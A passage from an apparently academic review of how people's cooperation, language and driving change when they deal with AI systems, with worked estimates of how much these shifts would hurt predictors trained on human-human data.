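In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the two by asking players what they expected as well as what they chose. They recruited Americans online for one-off games, some against a person and some against an AI that cooperated as often as people did in the same role. In their version of the Trust game, the first player can end the game at once, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player, who then chooses between 70 points each and 100 points for themselves with nothing for the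 first player.

Among second players, 75% returned the trust when the first player was human, compared with 34% when it was an AI. Distrust can't explain this gap, because second players chose after learning that their partner had trusted them. They had also expected about the same from both kinds of partner (79% predicted that the human would trust them, and 83% that the AI would).

The results were less decisive in games where both players choose at the same time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation fell from 49% with a human partner to 36% with a machine. In Chicken, where a player does best by pushing ahead while the other gives way and both do worst if neither gives way, it fell from 69% to 56%. Expectations again did not differ significantly between human and machine partners. Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests, and on two-sided tests both drops in cooperation would narrowly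 miss the usual 5% threshold.

Karpus and colleagues found no significant gap between cooperation with an AI and with a human in two cases where people could not gain by exploiting their partner. Among first players in the Trust game, who had no chance to exploit their partner, 78% trusted the AI and 74% trusted a human. In the Stag Hunt, where defecting against a cooperative partner earns the defector less money, 80% cooperated with the AI and 86% with a human. The researchers took this as evidence that people cooperate less with machines when they can gain by exploiting them.

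The Stag Hunt result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the drop was six percentage points with only about 100 people in each group. Dvorak and colleagues also found a six-point drop in their Stag Hunt, and it was highly significant in their much larger sample. Exploitation does not explain a drop in that game, but distrust could. Their participants also rated the AI as less trustworthy and less cooperative than people, and were 12 points less likely to send it money in the Trust game, where the sender has nobody to exploit. This distrust was misplaced in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, where ChatGPT always cooperated, but in the Trust game it often returned little.

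It isn't clear why one group of participants distrusted the AI and the other did not. Karpus and colleagues first described their AI as being developed to reason much as humans do, which could have reassured people. But when they dropped that description in later experiments, people still did not expect less cooperation from the AI than from a human. Dvorak and colleagues used a named product and showed people samples of its output. The two groups also came from different countries and took part in different years. People probably both distrust and exploit machines, and how much they do each probably depends on the machine and what they have heard about it.

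People can also expect a machine to be more rational than a person. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) had 72 students play a guessing game against other students and then against ChatGPT and Claude. In the game, three players each pick a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins £3. A player who expects the others to guess 50 on average should guess lower, but so should the others, and following this reasoning to its end leads everyone to zero.

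The students guessed 29 on average against people and 23 against the models. The share who guessed zero rose from 4% to 15%. Of the 11 students who guessed zero against the models, six explained that the models could reason their way to zero, and four that the models would cooperate by all choosing the same number and splitting the prize. Both models guessed 50. Any guess below 50 beats two opponents at 50, so students who expected perfect reasoning would have won, and winning would not have shown them that they were wrong about the models.

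The difference is fairly fragile. Everyone played against people first, so some students may have understood the game better by the time they met the models. In one of the four sessions the human version came at the start, and without that session the gap shrinks to about four points and is no longer significant. The average also combines changes in both directions. Half the students guessed lower against the models, by 18 points on average, while 38% guessed higher, by 7. A developer who moved every forecast down by six points would be wrong for most of them. Barak and Costa-Gomes warn that assumptions about behaviour based on human-only data may fail once language models take part.

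### Whether anyone is harmed, and whether anyone feels guilty

If people knowingly exploit machines, it may be because they do not feel guilty about it or because they think nobody loses anything. These reasons are hard to separate, since someone who believes that nobody was harmed has little to feel guilty about.

Karpus and colleagues designed a game in which the partner takes a risk for the player's sake with nothing extra to gain. Of the players who received this kindness, 43% returned it when the partner was a human and 22% when it was an AI. Those who kept everything reported less guilt when the partner was an AI. But players reported their feelings after choosing, so those feelings could be a result of the decision, or a justification of it, rather than its cause.

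Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, had 600 people in Japan play the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma, and compared them with the earlier American participants. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 41% of the Japanese participants cooperated with a human and 42% with an AI. In the Trust game, 66% of second players returned a human's trust and 56% returned an AI's. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the researchers describe exploitation of machines as absent in Japan.

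The Trust game data are too weak to show that people in Japan return trust to AI partners as often as to human ones. The researchers calculated that the study had only a 23% chance of detecting a drop in Japan of the size they observed. If the rate for human partners is fixed at 66%, their interval allows a rate for AI partners anywhere from about 39% to 71%. The evidence that Japan and the United States differ is stronger. The machine label cut the odds of returning trust by 83% in the United States and by 35% in Japan, a significant difference. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the researchers could not rule out that people in the two countries exploit machines equally.

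Guilt differed in the same direction. On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans who had exploited a cooperative partner reported an average guilt of 1.5 if the partner was human and 0.7 if it was an AI. Japanese participants reported an average of 2.5 for exploiting an AI, similar to their guilt about exploiting a human. This fits the idea that guilt restrains people, but the two samples also differed in language, recruitment site and much else. Still, developers have reason not to assume that a correction estimated in one country will work in another.

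von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, tested the role of harm by changing who received the machine's earnings. They had 899 Americans make 30 choices each between two ways of dividing money, one of them better for the chooser and the other more generous. In some games the partner had no say, and in others the partner had moved first, in a way that was either kind or unkind. People chose the generous option this often:

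| Partner and recipient of its earnings | Generous choices |
|---|---|
| Human partner | 29.9% |
| Machine, earnings go to another participant | 24.3% |
| Machine, earnings go to its programmer | 23.5% |
| Machine, nothing said about its earnings | 14.5% |
| Machine, keeps its earnings | 13.4% |
| Machine, nobody receives its earnings | 9.4% |

The gap between a human partner and a machine whose earnings go to nobody is about 21 percentage points. Paying the machine's earnings to a person closes around 70% of that gap. The remaining five or six points seem to come from having a machine in between, though people may also care less about a recipient who is not directly involved.

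von Schenk and colleagues also estimated how much people would give up for a partner who was earning less than they were. To raise the partner's earnings by £1, people would pay about 53p for a human and about 31p for a machine with a human recipient. For a machine without one they would pay almost nothing. When they were the ones earning less, it made no difference whether the partner was a human or a machine, so a lack of concern for machines doesn't extend to being happy to earn less than one.

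Some of the earlier results may differ because of whether a real person stood to lose. In the Trust game of Dvorak and colleagues, where a real person received the money, second players returned 2.35 units when ChatGPT had trusted them, only 8% less than the 2.55 they returned when a person had. In the American Trust game of Karpus and colleagues, no other participant stood to lose when the partner was an AI, and the share who returned the trust fell by more than half. The two games differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. Karpus and colleagues later told some participants that the AI was earning money for an institution, and people still exploited it, perhaps because they care less about an institution than about a person.

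Of 160 earlier studies that von Schenk and colleagues checked, 132 told participants nothing about what happened to the machine's earnings, which left open whether selfishness toward the machine harmed anyone. In their own experiment, players who were told nothing were about as selfish as players who were told that the machine kept the money. Afterwards, 42% of the players who were told nothing said they believed that nobody received the money, compared with 18% of people who only read the same instructions and had no money at stake. Players seem to have adopted the belief that made selfishness easier to justify. So when a developer measures what people believe about a machine, those beliefs may partly result from what people want to do.

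People may also hold machines to different norms. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?*, asked 1,153 people in Britain to rate how socially appropriate it would be to split £10 in each of 11 ways. Half rated splits made by a person, and half rated splits made by a language model on a person's behalf. People rated the model's offers as less appropriate, although the most common judgement did not change. This could help explain why people might reject a machine's offer. It does less to explain why people give machines less money, because the ratings concern what the machine does, not what people owe it.

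### Newer language models that can talk

Much of this evidence is old for such a fast-changing technology. Makovi and colleagues collected their data in 2021 and 2022, when most people probably understood "machine" differently than they do now. Newer experiments use language models that can discuss the game with participants, and in some of them the penalty has disappeared.

Between March and June 2026, Anwar and Georgalos had 234 people at two British universities play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Most knew they were playing against GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, and the rest played against another participant. Each person played seven games, each with an 80% chance of continuing after every round. People who could not communicate with the AI cooperated in 49% of rounds. Chatting with it once before each game raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round raised it to 85%.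 People who chatted with another human before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points less than those who chatted with the AI, though this gap was borderline significant overall and no longer significant in the last three games.

The identity effect may still be there, offset by the AI's good conduct, as with the fair agents of Wang and colleagues. The AI behaved differently from a person, cooperating in the first round of nearly every game and rarely defecting first. Participants could also chat for up to 120 seconds with the AI but only 40 seconds with a human, and those who played with humans came from a different university. Without a human-human group that could not chat, we can't tell whether the 49% includes a penalty.

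People can also decide differently with a machine even when they cooperate about as often overall. Anwar and Georgalos estimated which strategies best described participants paired with a human and participants paired with an AI, when both groups could chat before every round. With a human partner, 40% played tit-for-tat, which means copying the partner's last move, and 15% always cooperated. With the AI, almost nobody played tit-for-tat and 40% always cooperated. Anwar and Georgalos acknowledge that the data cannot separate these strategies very well, because defections were rare. A predictor fitted to the human-human games would be roughly right about how often people cooperate with the AI, but could be badly wrong about what they do after it defects. Because the AI seldom defects, the predictor's average error on the recorded games might not reveal this problem.

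### From a gap in behaviour to a predictor's error

These experiments measure behaviour, but hardly any of the researchers train a model on the human-human choices and test how well it predicts the human-machine ones. Von Schenk and colleagues did train a classifier on choices made between people, but used it to decide the machine's moves.

The published rates are enough to calculate what would happen to a very simple predictor. Suppose a developer fits a model to the second players who faced a human in the American Trust game. If it has no other inputs, it learns to forecast a 0.75 probability that a player will return the trust. On new players who face a human, its expected Brier score is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.188. The developer then uses it on players who face an AI, 34% of whom return the trust. The expected score becomes

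$$0.34 \times (1 - 0.75)^2 + 0.66 \times 0.75^2 = 0.393$$

When people know their partner is a machine, the model's Brier score more than doubles and is worse than the 0.25 the developer would get by forecasting 0.5 every time. Of the 0.205 increase, 0.168 is miscalibration, which a model fitted to human-AI games could remove. The other 0.037 arises because the choices are less predictable. If the model only predicts the choice it rates more likely, its accuracy falls from 75% to 34%.

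The same calculation gives very different results for other gaps reported above:

| Choice | Rate with human | Rate with machine | Brier score, human | Brier score, machine | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returning trust, United States | 75% | 34% | 0.188 | 0.393 | 0.168 |
| Returning trust, Japan | 66% | 56% | 0.224 | 0.256 | 0.010 |
| Sending money to ChatGPT | 74% | 62% | 0.192 | 0.250 | 0.014 |
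| Prisoner's Dilemma with ChatGPT | 56% | 49% | 0.246 | 0.255 | 0.005 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, United States | 49% | 36% | 0.250 | 0.247 | 0.017 |
| Sharing when nobody receives the machine's earnings | 30% | 9% | 0.210 | 0.126 | 0.044 |

A statistically clear gap can have little effect on a predictor's score. The seven-point drop in the Prisoner's Dilemma with ChatGPT adds less than 0.01 to the score. In the last two rows, the score even improves because people are more consistently selfish and so easier to predict, although the forecasts are off by 13 and 21 percentage points.

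These figures are rough. The 34% comes from only 77 people, and sampling error alone means that the miscalibration in the first row could plausibly be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.27. A real predictor would also use more information, such as the history of the game, and might do better or worse than these base rates suggest. A developer cannot apply one standard correction for machines, because the gap in these experiments ranges from 41 points less cooperation with machines to about 8 points more. Choosing a correction would require knowing at least who people think receives the machine's earnings, what they expect it to do, and whether it can talk to them.

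## How people write and speak to machines

Many deployed predictors have to infer what people mean from how they word things. Researchers were already asking in the 1970s and 1980s whether people word things differently for a computer. In *Talking to a computer is not like talking to your best friend* (1988), Jönsson and Dahlbäck reported a Wizard-of-Oz study in which 17 people typed questions in Swedish about library books, university courses or hi-fi equipment to what looked like a computer, while a hidden person answered. This method let them collect such wording before a working interface existed.

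None of the 17 participants suspected that a human was answering them. They wrote tersely, and nearly a quarter of their queries were fragments such as "prerequisites?". They used few pronouns and made only two indirect requests, such as "Can you give me...". AI researchers of the time were building complex methods to interpret indirect requests, which are common in polite conversation between people.

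Jönsson and Dahlbäck had no comparison group that knew it was writing to a person, and their hidden operator deliberately wrote like a machine, so the users may have copied the operator's style. But they describe an experiment by Guindon and colleagues in which people avoided casual fragments even though the supposed computer almost never misunderstood them. Guindon and colleagues concluded that people's prior beliefs about an adviser can shape their language. Linguists came to call this way of writing and speaking "computer talk".

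By 1993 the Swedish group had concluded that conversation between people was an unreliable guide to the style and complexity of what users would type to a computer. In *Wizard of Oz Studies*, Dahlbäck, Jönsson and Ahrenberg added that logs from existing interfaces are of limited use for designing new ones, because users adapt to the language of the system they have. By the same argument, findings from the 1980s may not hold for people who write to a modern language model.

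### Messages to chatbots and to human agents

Zhang and Yu, who trained an intent classifier on customers' opening messages, also compared how customers write to human agents and to chatbots built on language models. They had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score messages from the early part of each chat on six qualities, from 1 to 5. They published only relative differences:

| Quality | Messages to human agents, relative to messages to chatbots |
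|---|---|
| Politeness and formality | +14.5% |
| Grammar | +5.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +1.4% |
| Informativeness | −0.5% |
| Clarity of the request | −0.5% |
| Strength of emotion | −0.9% |

The first three differences are statistically significant and the last three are not. Customers were blunter with the chatbot but gave it just as much information. Zhang and Yu also describe messages to chatbots as shorter, although length is not one of the six scores.

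Early in a chat the counterpart has said very little, so its behaviour can't explain much of this gap. The gap could come from what customers believed they were talking to, but these were ordinary company chats, and the customers who reached a human agent may have had different problems or more patience. Zhang and Yu summarise a 2024 study by Gnewuch and colleagues that comes closer to isolating the effect of belief. It compared customers of a service run jointly by humans and software, some of whom knew humans were involved and some of whom didn't. Those who knew wrote longer messages with more complex sentences, mainly because they cared what impression they made.

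A developer without human-machine data might have a language model play the user. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) compares such simulated users with real people talking to an assistant. The real people were polite about 5% of the time and otherwise almost always neutral, while the simulated users were always polite.

### Whether the change in style hurts a classifier

Zhang and Yu tested their classifier, which had learned only from messages to human agents, on 1,357 messages to chatbots. They also had Claude rewrite the training messages in two ways, keeping the meaning. One version was terse, so that a polite request for help with a trip to Paris became "paris next month. flights hotels?". The other was "enriched", with more formal wording and added courtesies. They then trained the same model on each set separately and on all three together. The table gives each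 set's style scores, and the resulting accuracy on chatbot messages, relative to the original messages:

| Training set | Grammar | Politeness | Vocabulary | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original messages to human agents | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Terse rewrites | −15.8% | −18.7% | −12.8% | −2.6% |
| Enriched rewrites | +56.9% | +67.5% | +47.7% | −1.8% |
| All three combined | +35.3% | +44.5% | +31.1% | +2.9% |

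Zhang and Yu conclude that a model works best with chatbot users if it is trained on a wide range of styles. They also tried having Claude rewrite blunt or ungrammatical chatbot messages in the style of messages to human agents, without changing the model. This lowered accuracy by 1.9%, perhaps because the rewriting removed cues to what the customer wanted.

These results omit the most important figure, the original classifier's accuracy on new messages to human agents. If it is 80% accurate on both those and chatbot messages, then the change in style does not reduce its accuracy, and the extra training data just made the classifier better in general. Zhang and Yu also did not train a model on real chatbot messages, which would have shown how much accuracy could be recovered.

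The gain from the combined set is also hard to attribute to variety, because that set is up to three times as large as the others. A fairer test would have cut it to the same size. The set probably didn't help by resembling the way chatbot users write, because its messages were on average much more polite than the originals, and chatbot users are less polite.

The terse rewrites exaggerated the users' style, so their poor result does not show that matching that style fails. Real chatbot messages scored about 5% lower on grammar and about 1% lower on vocabulary than messages to human agents, while the rewrites scored 16% and 13% lower. The changes in accuracy are also small. Zhang and Yu call the 2.9% improvement significant, but it amounts to at most 39 of the 1,357 test messages.

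The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that the style shift makes this kind of predictor much less accurate. A modern language model's pretraining data presumably includes plenty of blunt, ungrammatical text, and the messages were as informative as before.

### Larger losses in speech

The losses look larger for an older kind of predictor, which labels each utterance with a dialogue act, such as asking a question, agreeing or giving an opinion. Many such models learn from Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls between Americans. *MIDAS* (2019) reports that a model trained on Switchboard labelled 47% of utterances correctly when people were talking to a machine. Good models of the period scored between about 73% and 77% on Switchboard itself.

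That gap of more than 25 points comes from comparing different models, and it probably has several causes. In live use, the words come from a speech recogniser that makes errors, whereas Switchboard has careful human transcripts. People also give machines commands such as "dim the light", which are much rarer in telephone calls.

Ahmadvand, Choi and Agichtein (2020), in *Contextual Dialogue Act Classification for Open-Domain Conversational Agents*, give a better idea of how much of the loss is avoidable. They labelled about 3,000 utterances from people chatting with a program on Amazon's Alexa. A model trained only on those utterances was 73.3% accurate, while one trained first on the human-human conversations in Switchboard and then on the Alexa chats reached 75.3%. Human-human data therefore helped a little when the model was also trained on human-machine data. The same design scored 76.7%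 on Switchboard, which had 42 possible labels compared with 13 for Alexa.

Fewer labels should make the task easier, so what people say to the machine seems harder to label. It was harder for people too. Two annotators agreed on 79% of the Alexa utterances, compared with a reported 84% for Switchboard. Some of the error is therefore probably unavoidable.

Utterances to Alexa averaged only 2.8 words, and a reply like "Oh, yeah" can be an answer, an agreement or just a sign of listening. People may speak so briefly because they are talking to a machine, but the program's frequent offers also encourage short replies. In a sample conversation that Ahmadvand and colleagues wrote to illustrate the system, the program ends nearly every turn with an offer, such as to explain why dogs have wet noses. Acceptances and rejections made up more than a third of what real users said. A person who asked one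 yes-or-no question after another would presumably get short answers too.

Machines also misunderstand people in ways that other people do not. *A Survey of Available Corpora for Building Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (2015) quotes a 2007 warning by Williams and Young that human-human conversations are unsuitable for building dialogue systems, partly because they lack the pattern of errors that machines make. A predictor trained on telephone calls between people has few examples of someone slowly repeating a request for the third time. The developers of *Viola* (2021), another chat program for Alexa, put some of the blame on users' attitudes, writing that people are often capricious or malicious and do not treat the program as an equal. They give no figures, and none of these studies compares how people treat the same program when it is labelled a human and when it is labelled a machine,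 so the effects of the program's conduct cannot be separated from the effects of its identity.

### Echoing a partner's words

People in conversation tend to pick up each other's words, mostly without noticing. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, finds that they do this with ChatGPT about as much as with other people, which at first seems to contradict Zhang and Yu.

Blevins used real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages, and for comparison two collections of English conversations between people, one of everyday dialogues and one of technical support chats. For a given type of word, let $m$ mean that the partner's message contains it and $u$ that the person's reply does. The convergence score is

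$$C = P(u \mid m) - P(u)$$

which is how much more often people use the word type right after their partner has used it than they do in general. Blevins averaged this over classes of function words, such as articles and pronouns, and separately over 100 common nouns.

| Who is replying to whom (English) | Function words | Nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Person to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| Person to person, everyday dialogues | 0.036 | 0.132 |
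| Person to person, technical support | 0.020–0.022 | 0.103–0.104 |
| ChatGPT to person | 0.068 | 0.442 |

ChatGPT echoes its users far more than they echo it. Users echo ChatGPT about as much as people echo each other, except that they pick up negations such as "not" from ChatGPT, which people hardly do from each other.

These findings are compatible with Zhang and Yu's because the convergence score subtracts the person's usual rate. Suppose that customers write "please" in 40% of their messages to human agents and in 20% of their messages to a chatbot. If a "please" from the agent or chatbot raises those rates to 44% and 24%, the score is 0.04 in both cases. A model trained on the human-human chats would predict this increase correctly but overestimate how often customers write "please" to the chatbot by 20 percentage points.

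The score also has a weakness when one side writes long messages. The formula above can be rewritten as

$$C = P(\text{not } m)\,\big[P(u \mid m) - P(u \mid \text{not } m)\big]$$

so it shrinks towards zero when nearly every message from the partner contains the word type. If ChatGPT uses an article in 98% of its replies, even a user who used articles only when ChatGPT did would score just 0.02. Messages in the English ChatGPT conversations were, on average, more than ten times as long as those between people. People may therefore echo ChatGPT's function words more than the comparison suggests. On the other hand, two messages about the same subject will share nouns whether or not anyone is echoing.

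Blevins mentions an earlier study by Bhatt and Rios in which people accommodated bots differently from humans, and suggests that those bots were too incoherent to trigger the normal habit. If so, this part of the gap has closed as chatbots have improved, and a model trained on conversations between people may now be able to predict how people echo chatbots.

*Talking Past the Machine* (Mitiaeva and Xiao, 2026) used the same collection of ChatGPT conversations but measured how similar each message was to the one before it in vocabulary, function words, markers of rapport and sentiment. By this measure, users and ChatGPT drifted apart as conversations went on, while Blevins had found no consistent trend. When a person hedged or softened a statement to another person, the reply tended to be more similar to that statement, but when ChatGPT did so, the user's reply tended to be less similar.

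A reversal like this would be worse for a predictor than a change in overall rates. If a model always forecasts too much politeness, a developer can lower the forecast, but a model that has learned the human pattern would move its forecast the wrong way every time ChatGPT hedged. The evidence for a reversal is only correlational, though. The people in the human-human conversations were equals who had been given articles to discuss, while ChatGPT's users were mostly asking it for things. ChatGPT may also hedge most when it can't do what the user wants, and then the user would naturally change the subject or rephrase.

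### Interviews by a virtual agent

One contest came close to directly testing what happens to a predictor when a machine takes over from a person. Ringeval, Cummins and colleagues (2019), in *AVEC 2019 Workshop and Challenge*, asked teams to estimate how depressed people were from recordings of interviews with Ellie, an animated woman on a screen. In some interviews a hidden person chose what Ellie said and when she nodded or smiled, and in others software did. The training and development data contained both kinds of interview, but software alone controlled Ellie in every test interview.

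The target was each person's score on a depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 24. The organisers measured success mainly by the concordance correlation coefficient,

$$\text{CCC} = \frac{2\rho\,\sigma_x\sigma_y}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + (\mu_x - \mu_y)^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation between predicted and true scores, and the $\mu$ and $\sigma$ terms are their means and standard deviations. It equals 1 only if every prediction is exactly right, and a model loses marks for predictions that are too high overall or too bunched together, even if they rank people correctly.

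The organisers' baseline model, which averaged predictions from several kinds of audio and video features, scored 0.336 on the development interviews and 0.111 on the test interviews. Its root mean square error rose from 5.03 to 6.37 points. The four single-feature models they ran on both sets also did worse on the test interviews. Ringeval and colleagues concluded that depression seems harder to recognise when AI alone runs the interview.

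There are several reasons to doubt that the change of interviewer caused the whole drop:

- The development and test sets had only 56 people each. Treating the two scores as ordinary correlations, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in five.
- The organisers used the development set to choose settings and to pick which features to carry forward, which tends to flatter the development score.
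- Another task in the same contest, predicting people's mood from stories they told to a camera, involved no change of interviewer. The combined baselines there fell too, from 0.417 to 0.278 with one training method and from 0.464 to 0.236 with another.
- The error of 6.37 was lower than the 6.97 of the 2017 contest's baseline, which used only interviews with a human operator. The 2017 model was much simpler, however, and the best entry that year reached 4.99.

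The depression score fell by two-thirds, while one mood score fell by a third and the other by half, so the interviewer may have made some difference. Because the training data included some automated interviews, the contest could understate the drop for a model trained only on human-run ones.

If the effect is real, it probably comes from how the interviewer behaves. People saw the same animated character, Ellie, in both kinds of interview, but a human operator and a program ask different follow-up questions. The operator's choices can reveal a lot about the participant. In *DAIC-WOZ*, Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) used only the human-run interviews to train one model on the participants' words and another on Ellie's. The model trained on Ellie's words was slightly better at identifying who was depressed, with an F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false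 alarms) of 0.88 compared with 0.85.

Operators asked more about past mental health problems when someone mentioned a diagnosis, and the model learned to rely on those questions. A program that follows up differently would make this shortcut unreliable. The contest baseline used sound and video rather than transcripts, so it could not have used Ellie's questions this way. But a good follow-up question also gets people to talk longer and with more feeling, which would show in their voices and faces.

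In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gratch, Lucas and colleagues used the same character, Ellie, to study what people believed about their interviewer separately from how the interview was actually run. They recruited 239 people and told some that Ellie was automated, and others that a person in another room was controlling her like a puppet and could see and hear them. In each group, software ran some of the interviews and a person ran the others.

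People who thought Ellie was automated reported less fear of being judged than those who thought a person was in control (an average of 16.5 versus 18.6). They also did less to present themselves in a good light (56.3 versus 59.8), although that difference was only just significant. Whether a person or software actually ran the interview had no detectable effect on either measure. It affected only usability ratings, which were higher when a person ran the system, probably because the software made more mistakes.

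The measures were questionnaires filled in afterwards, not counts of what people disclosed. The group's university, USC, also reported that interviewees were more honest about their symptoms when they believed no human was observing. The analysis excluded more than a third of participants, either because an operator had learned what the participant had been told or because the participant did not believe it. People who accept such a story may differ from those who don't. The experiment also changed two beliefs at once, that a machine was asking the questions and that nobody was watching. Someone who knows that a doctor will read the transcript of an automated interview might be just as guarded as with a person.

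Zhang and Yu found no such difference in how much customers told a chatbot, but customers have little reason to be embarrassed about a late parcel. In a clinical interview, extra candour could mislead a model trained on people who thought a human was listening. If people admit sleep problems to a human interviewer only when the problems are severe, the model will learn to treat the admission as a sign of serious depression. If people with milder problems also admit them to a machine, the model will overestimate how depressed they are.

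## Drivers and pedestrians around automated vehicles and robots

People in traffic mostly respond to a machine by moving, so researchers measure their responses in metres and seconds. A driver who wants to change lanes has to decide whether the space in front of a car in the next lane is big enough. Engineers call this decision gap acceptance, and often model it with a logistic curve:

$$P(\text{accept} \mid g, u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 g + \beta_2 u)}}$$

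Here $g$ is the distance to the car that would end up behind the driver, $u$ is how much faster the driver is going than that car, and the $\beta$ values are estimated from recorded choices. If drivers accept smaller gaps in front of an automated car at the same relative speed, the curve has changed, which is concept shift. If only the gaps and speeds they encounter are different around automated cars, the curve still holds, and this is covariate shift.

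The usual measure of car following is time headway, the time the follower would take at its current speed to reach the current position of the car in front. A driver travelling 28 metres behind another car at 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h) has a headway of two seconds.

### Cutting in front of a Waymo

The largest comparison of gaps on real roads uses the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of recordings from Waymo's automated cars, whose sensors track the vehicles around them. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, searched 25,906 recordings of about nine seconds each and found 706 occasions when a human driver cut in front of the Waymo car and 3,172 when one cut in front of another human-driven car. When the car cutting in crossed into the lane, they measured the gap from its rear bumper to the front bumper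 of the car behind.

| Measure | In front of the Waymo | In front of a human-driven car |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Gaps of 5 to 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| Gaps of 10 m or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median speed difference between the two cars | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |
| Median slowing of the car behind over the next two seconds | 2.4 km/h | 1.4 km/h |

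The medians differ by two metres, which is very unlikely to be due to chance (the 95% intervals are 7.43 to 7.80 m and 9.14 to 9.99 m). Because the cut-ins in front of the Waymo happened at higher speeds, Alhuraish and colleagues repeated the comparison using only cases where the car behind was going 40 to 65 km/h. That left 291 cut-ins in front of the Waymo, with a median gap of 7.51 m, and 1,007 in front of human-driven cars, with a median of 9.25 m. A car going 50 km/h covers the remaining difference of 1.74 m in about an eighth of a second.

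A simple model fitted to the human-human cut-ins would predict a 52% chance of a gap under 10 metres, but 68% of the gaps in front of the Waymo were that short. Its Brier score would still be slightly better for the Waymo cut-ins (0.244) than for the human-human ones (0.250), because the gaps in front of the Waymo were more consistently under 10 metres.

### Whether those drivers were exploiting the car

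Alhuraish and colleagues suggest two explanations. Drivers may knowingly take advantage of a car they expect to brake, as Millard-Ball's game-theoretic analysis predicts, or they may feel safer in front of it without thinking about why. The researchers cite the larger speed difference in support of the first explanation, interpreting it as drivers closing in on the Waymo faster.

The paper's own figures suggest the opposite. It defines the speed difference as the speed of the car cutting in minus the speed of the car behind, so a median of +6.9 km/h means that the car cutting in was usually faster and the gap was growing. Just 61 of the 706 cut-ins had a calculable time to collision, which exists only when the car behind is catching up. The paper also states that the Waymo was at least as fast as the other car in 91% of cases, but this contradicts both figures and is probably a sign error.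 The example that the paper replays in detail is untypical, because the Waymo was catching up at 3 metres per second when the other car entered its lane.

The speed difference may explain part of the result, because a driver who is pulling away needs less room, and drivers were pulling away from the Waymo faster than from human-driven cars. The check at matched speeds does not rule this out, because it matched the speed of the car behind but not the difference in speed between the two cars.

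The smallest gaps are also awkward for the exploitation theory. Drivers who were sure that the Waymo would brake should have been more willing to squeeze in with less than 5 metres to spare, yet such gaps were rarer in front of the Waymo. Measurement error could have contributed to this. The comparison cars were up to 75 metres from the Waymo, and if its sensors located them less accurately than the Waymo located itself, the errors would have created extra gaps at both extremes. At least one of the published distances can't be right as defined. The median of the smallest distance during the lane change is 12.1 m in front of the Waymo, although the lane change includes the moment of entry, when the median gap was 7.58 m. (The numbers would fit together if the software had measured the smallest distance between the cars' centres.)

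More fundamentally, the dataset of cut-ins contains only the gaps that drivers accepted. Suppose drivers accept 20% of 7-metre gaps and 60% of 12-metre gaps, whether the car behind is a Waymo or driven by a human. If both sizes come up equally often, 25% of the cut-ins will be at 7 metres. If 7-metre gaps come up twice as often in front of a Waymo, that share rises to 40%, even though drivers are deciding in the same way. Fitting the logistic curve also requires data on the gaps that drivers rejected. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that the Waymo's tendency to leave more room ahead of itself might have affected the gaps. They also could not tell whether any driver had noticed that the car was automated.

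The two-metre difference is useful to a developer who wants to know how closely people cut in front of this car, but it doesn't show that their beliefs about the car made them cut in closer.

### How far to trust the recordings

In *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) compared the dataset with their own helicopter footage of driverless taxis, filmed in Phoenix and neighbouring Chandler, Arizona, in January 2023. They concluded that the dataset contains too few short headways and too little abrupt braking.

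One likely reason is that Waymo's software smooths the recorded movements. It works out each vehicle's path after the drive, using later moments as well as earlier ones, and this can remove sudden movements. In the Waymo data, the second human-driven car in a queue at a traffic light set off an average of 2.89 seconds after the first, compared with 2.31 seconds in an earlier study that used traffic cameras at three American intersections. Drivers at those intersections may have been quicker, but the times were longer in the Waymo data at every queue position the researchers compared.

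The recordings are also old, because Waymo has added new kinds of information since the first release in 2021 but no new driving. The taxis in Phoenix took about two seconds to follow the car ahead away from a light, less than any automated car in the dataset, though the researchers observed only seven cases. The researchers also observed ten human drivers setting off behind an automated car and found no significant difference from the Waymo data. Smoothing applies to both kinds of cut-in, so it would not obviously create a difference between them. But the recordings can only show how people responded to Waymo's cars as they drove before 2021, which may be a poor guide to how people respond to the current ones.

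### Following an automated car

Several teams have found that people drive closer behind automated cars than behind human-driven ones. In an analysis of Waymo recordings by Wen, Cui and Jian, the headway was 2.23 seconds behind an automated car and 2.38 seconds behind a human-driven one, a difference of about two metres at 50 km/h (cited in Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah, 2026, *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles*).

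The ride-hailing company Lyft also published recordings made by its automated test cars. *Large Car-following Data Based on Lyft level-5 Open Dataset* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) uses them to build a large collection of cases of human drivers following either an automated or a human-driven car.

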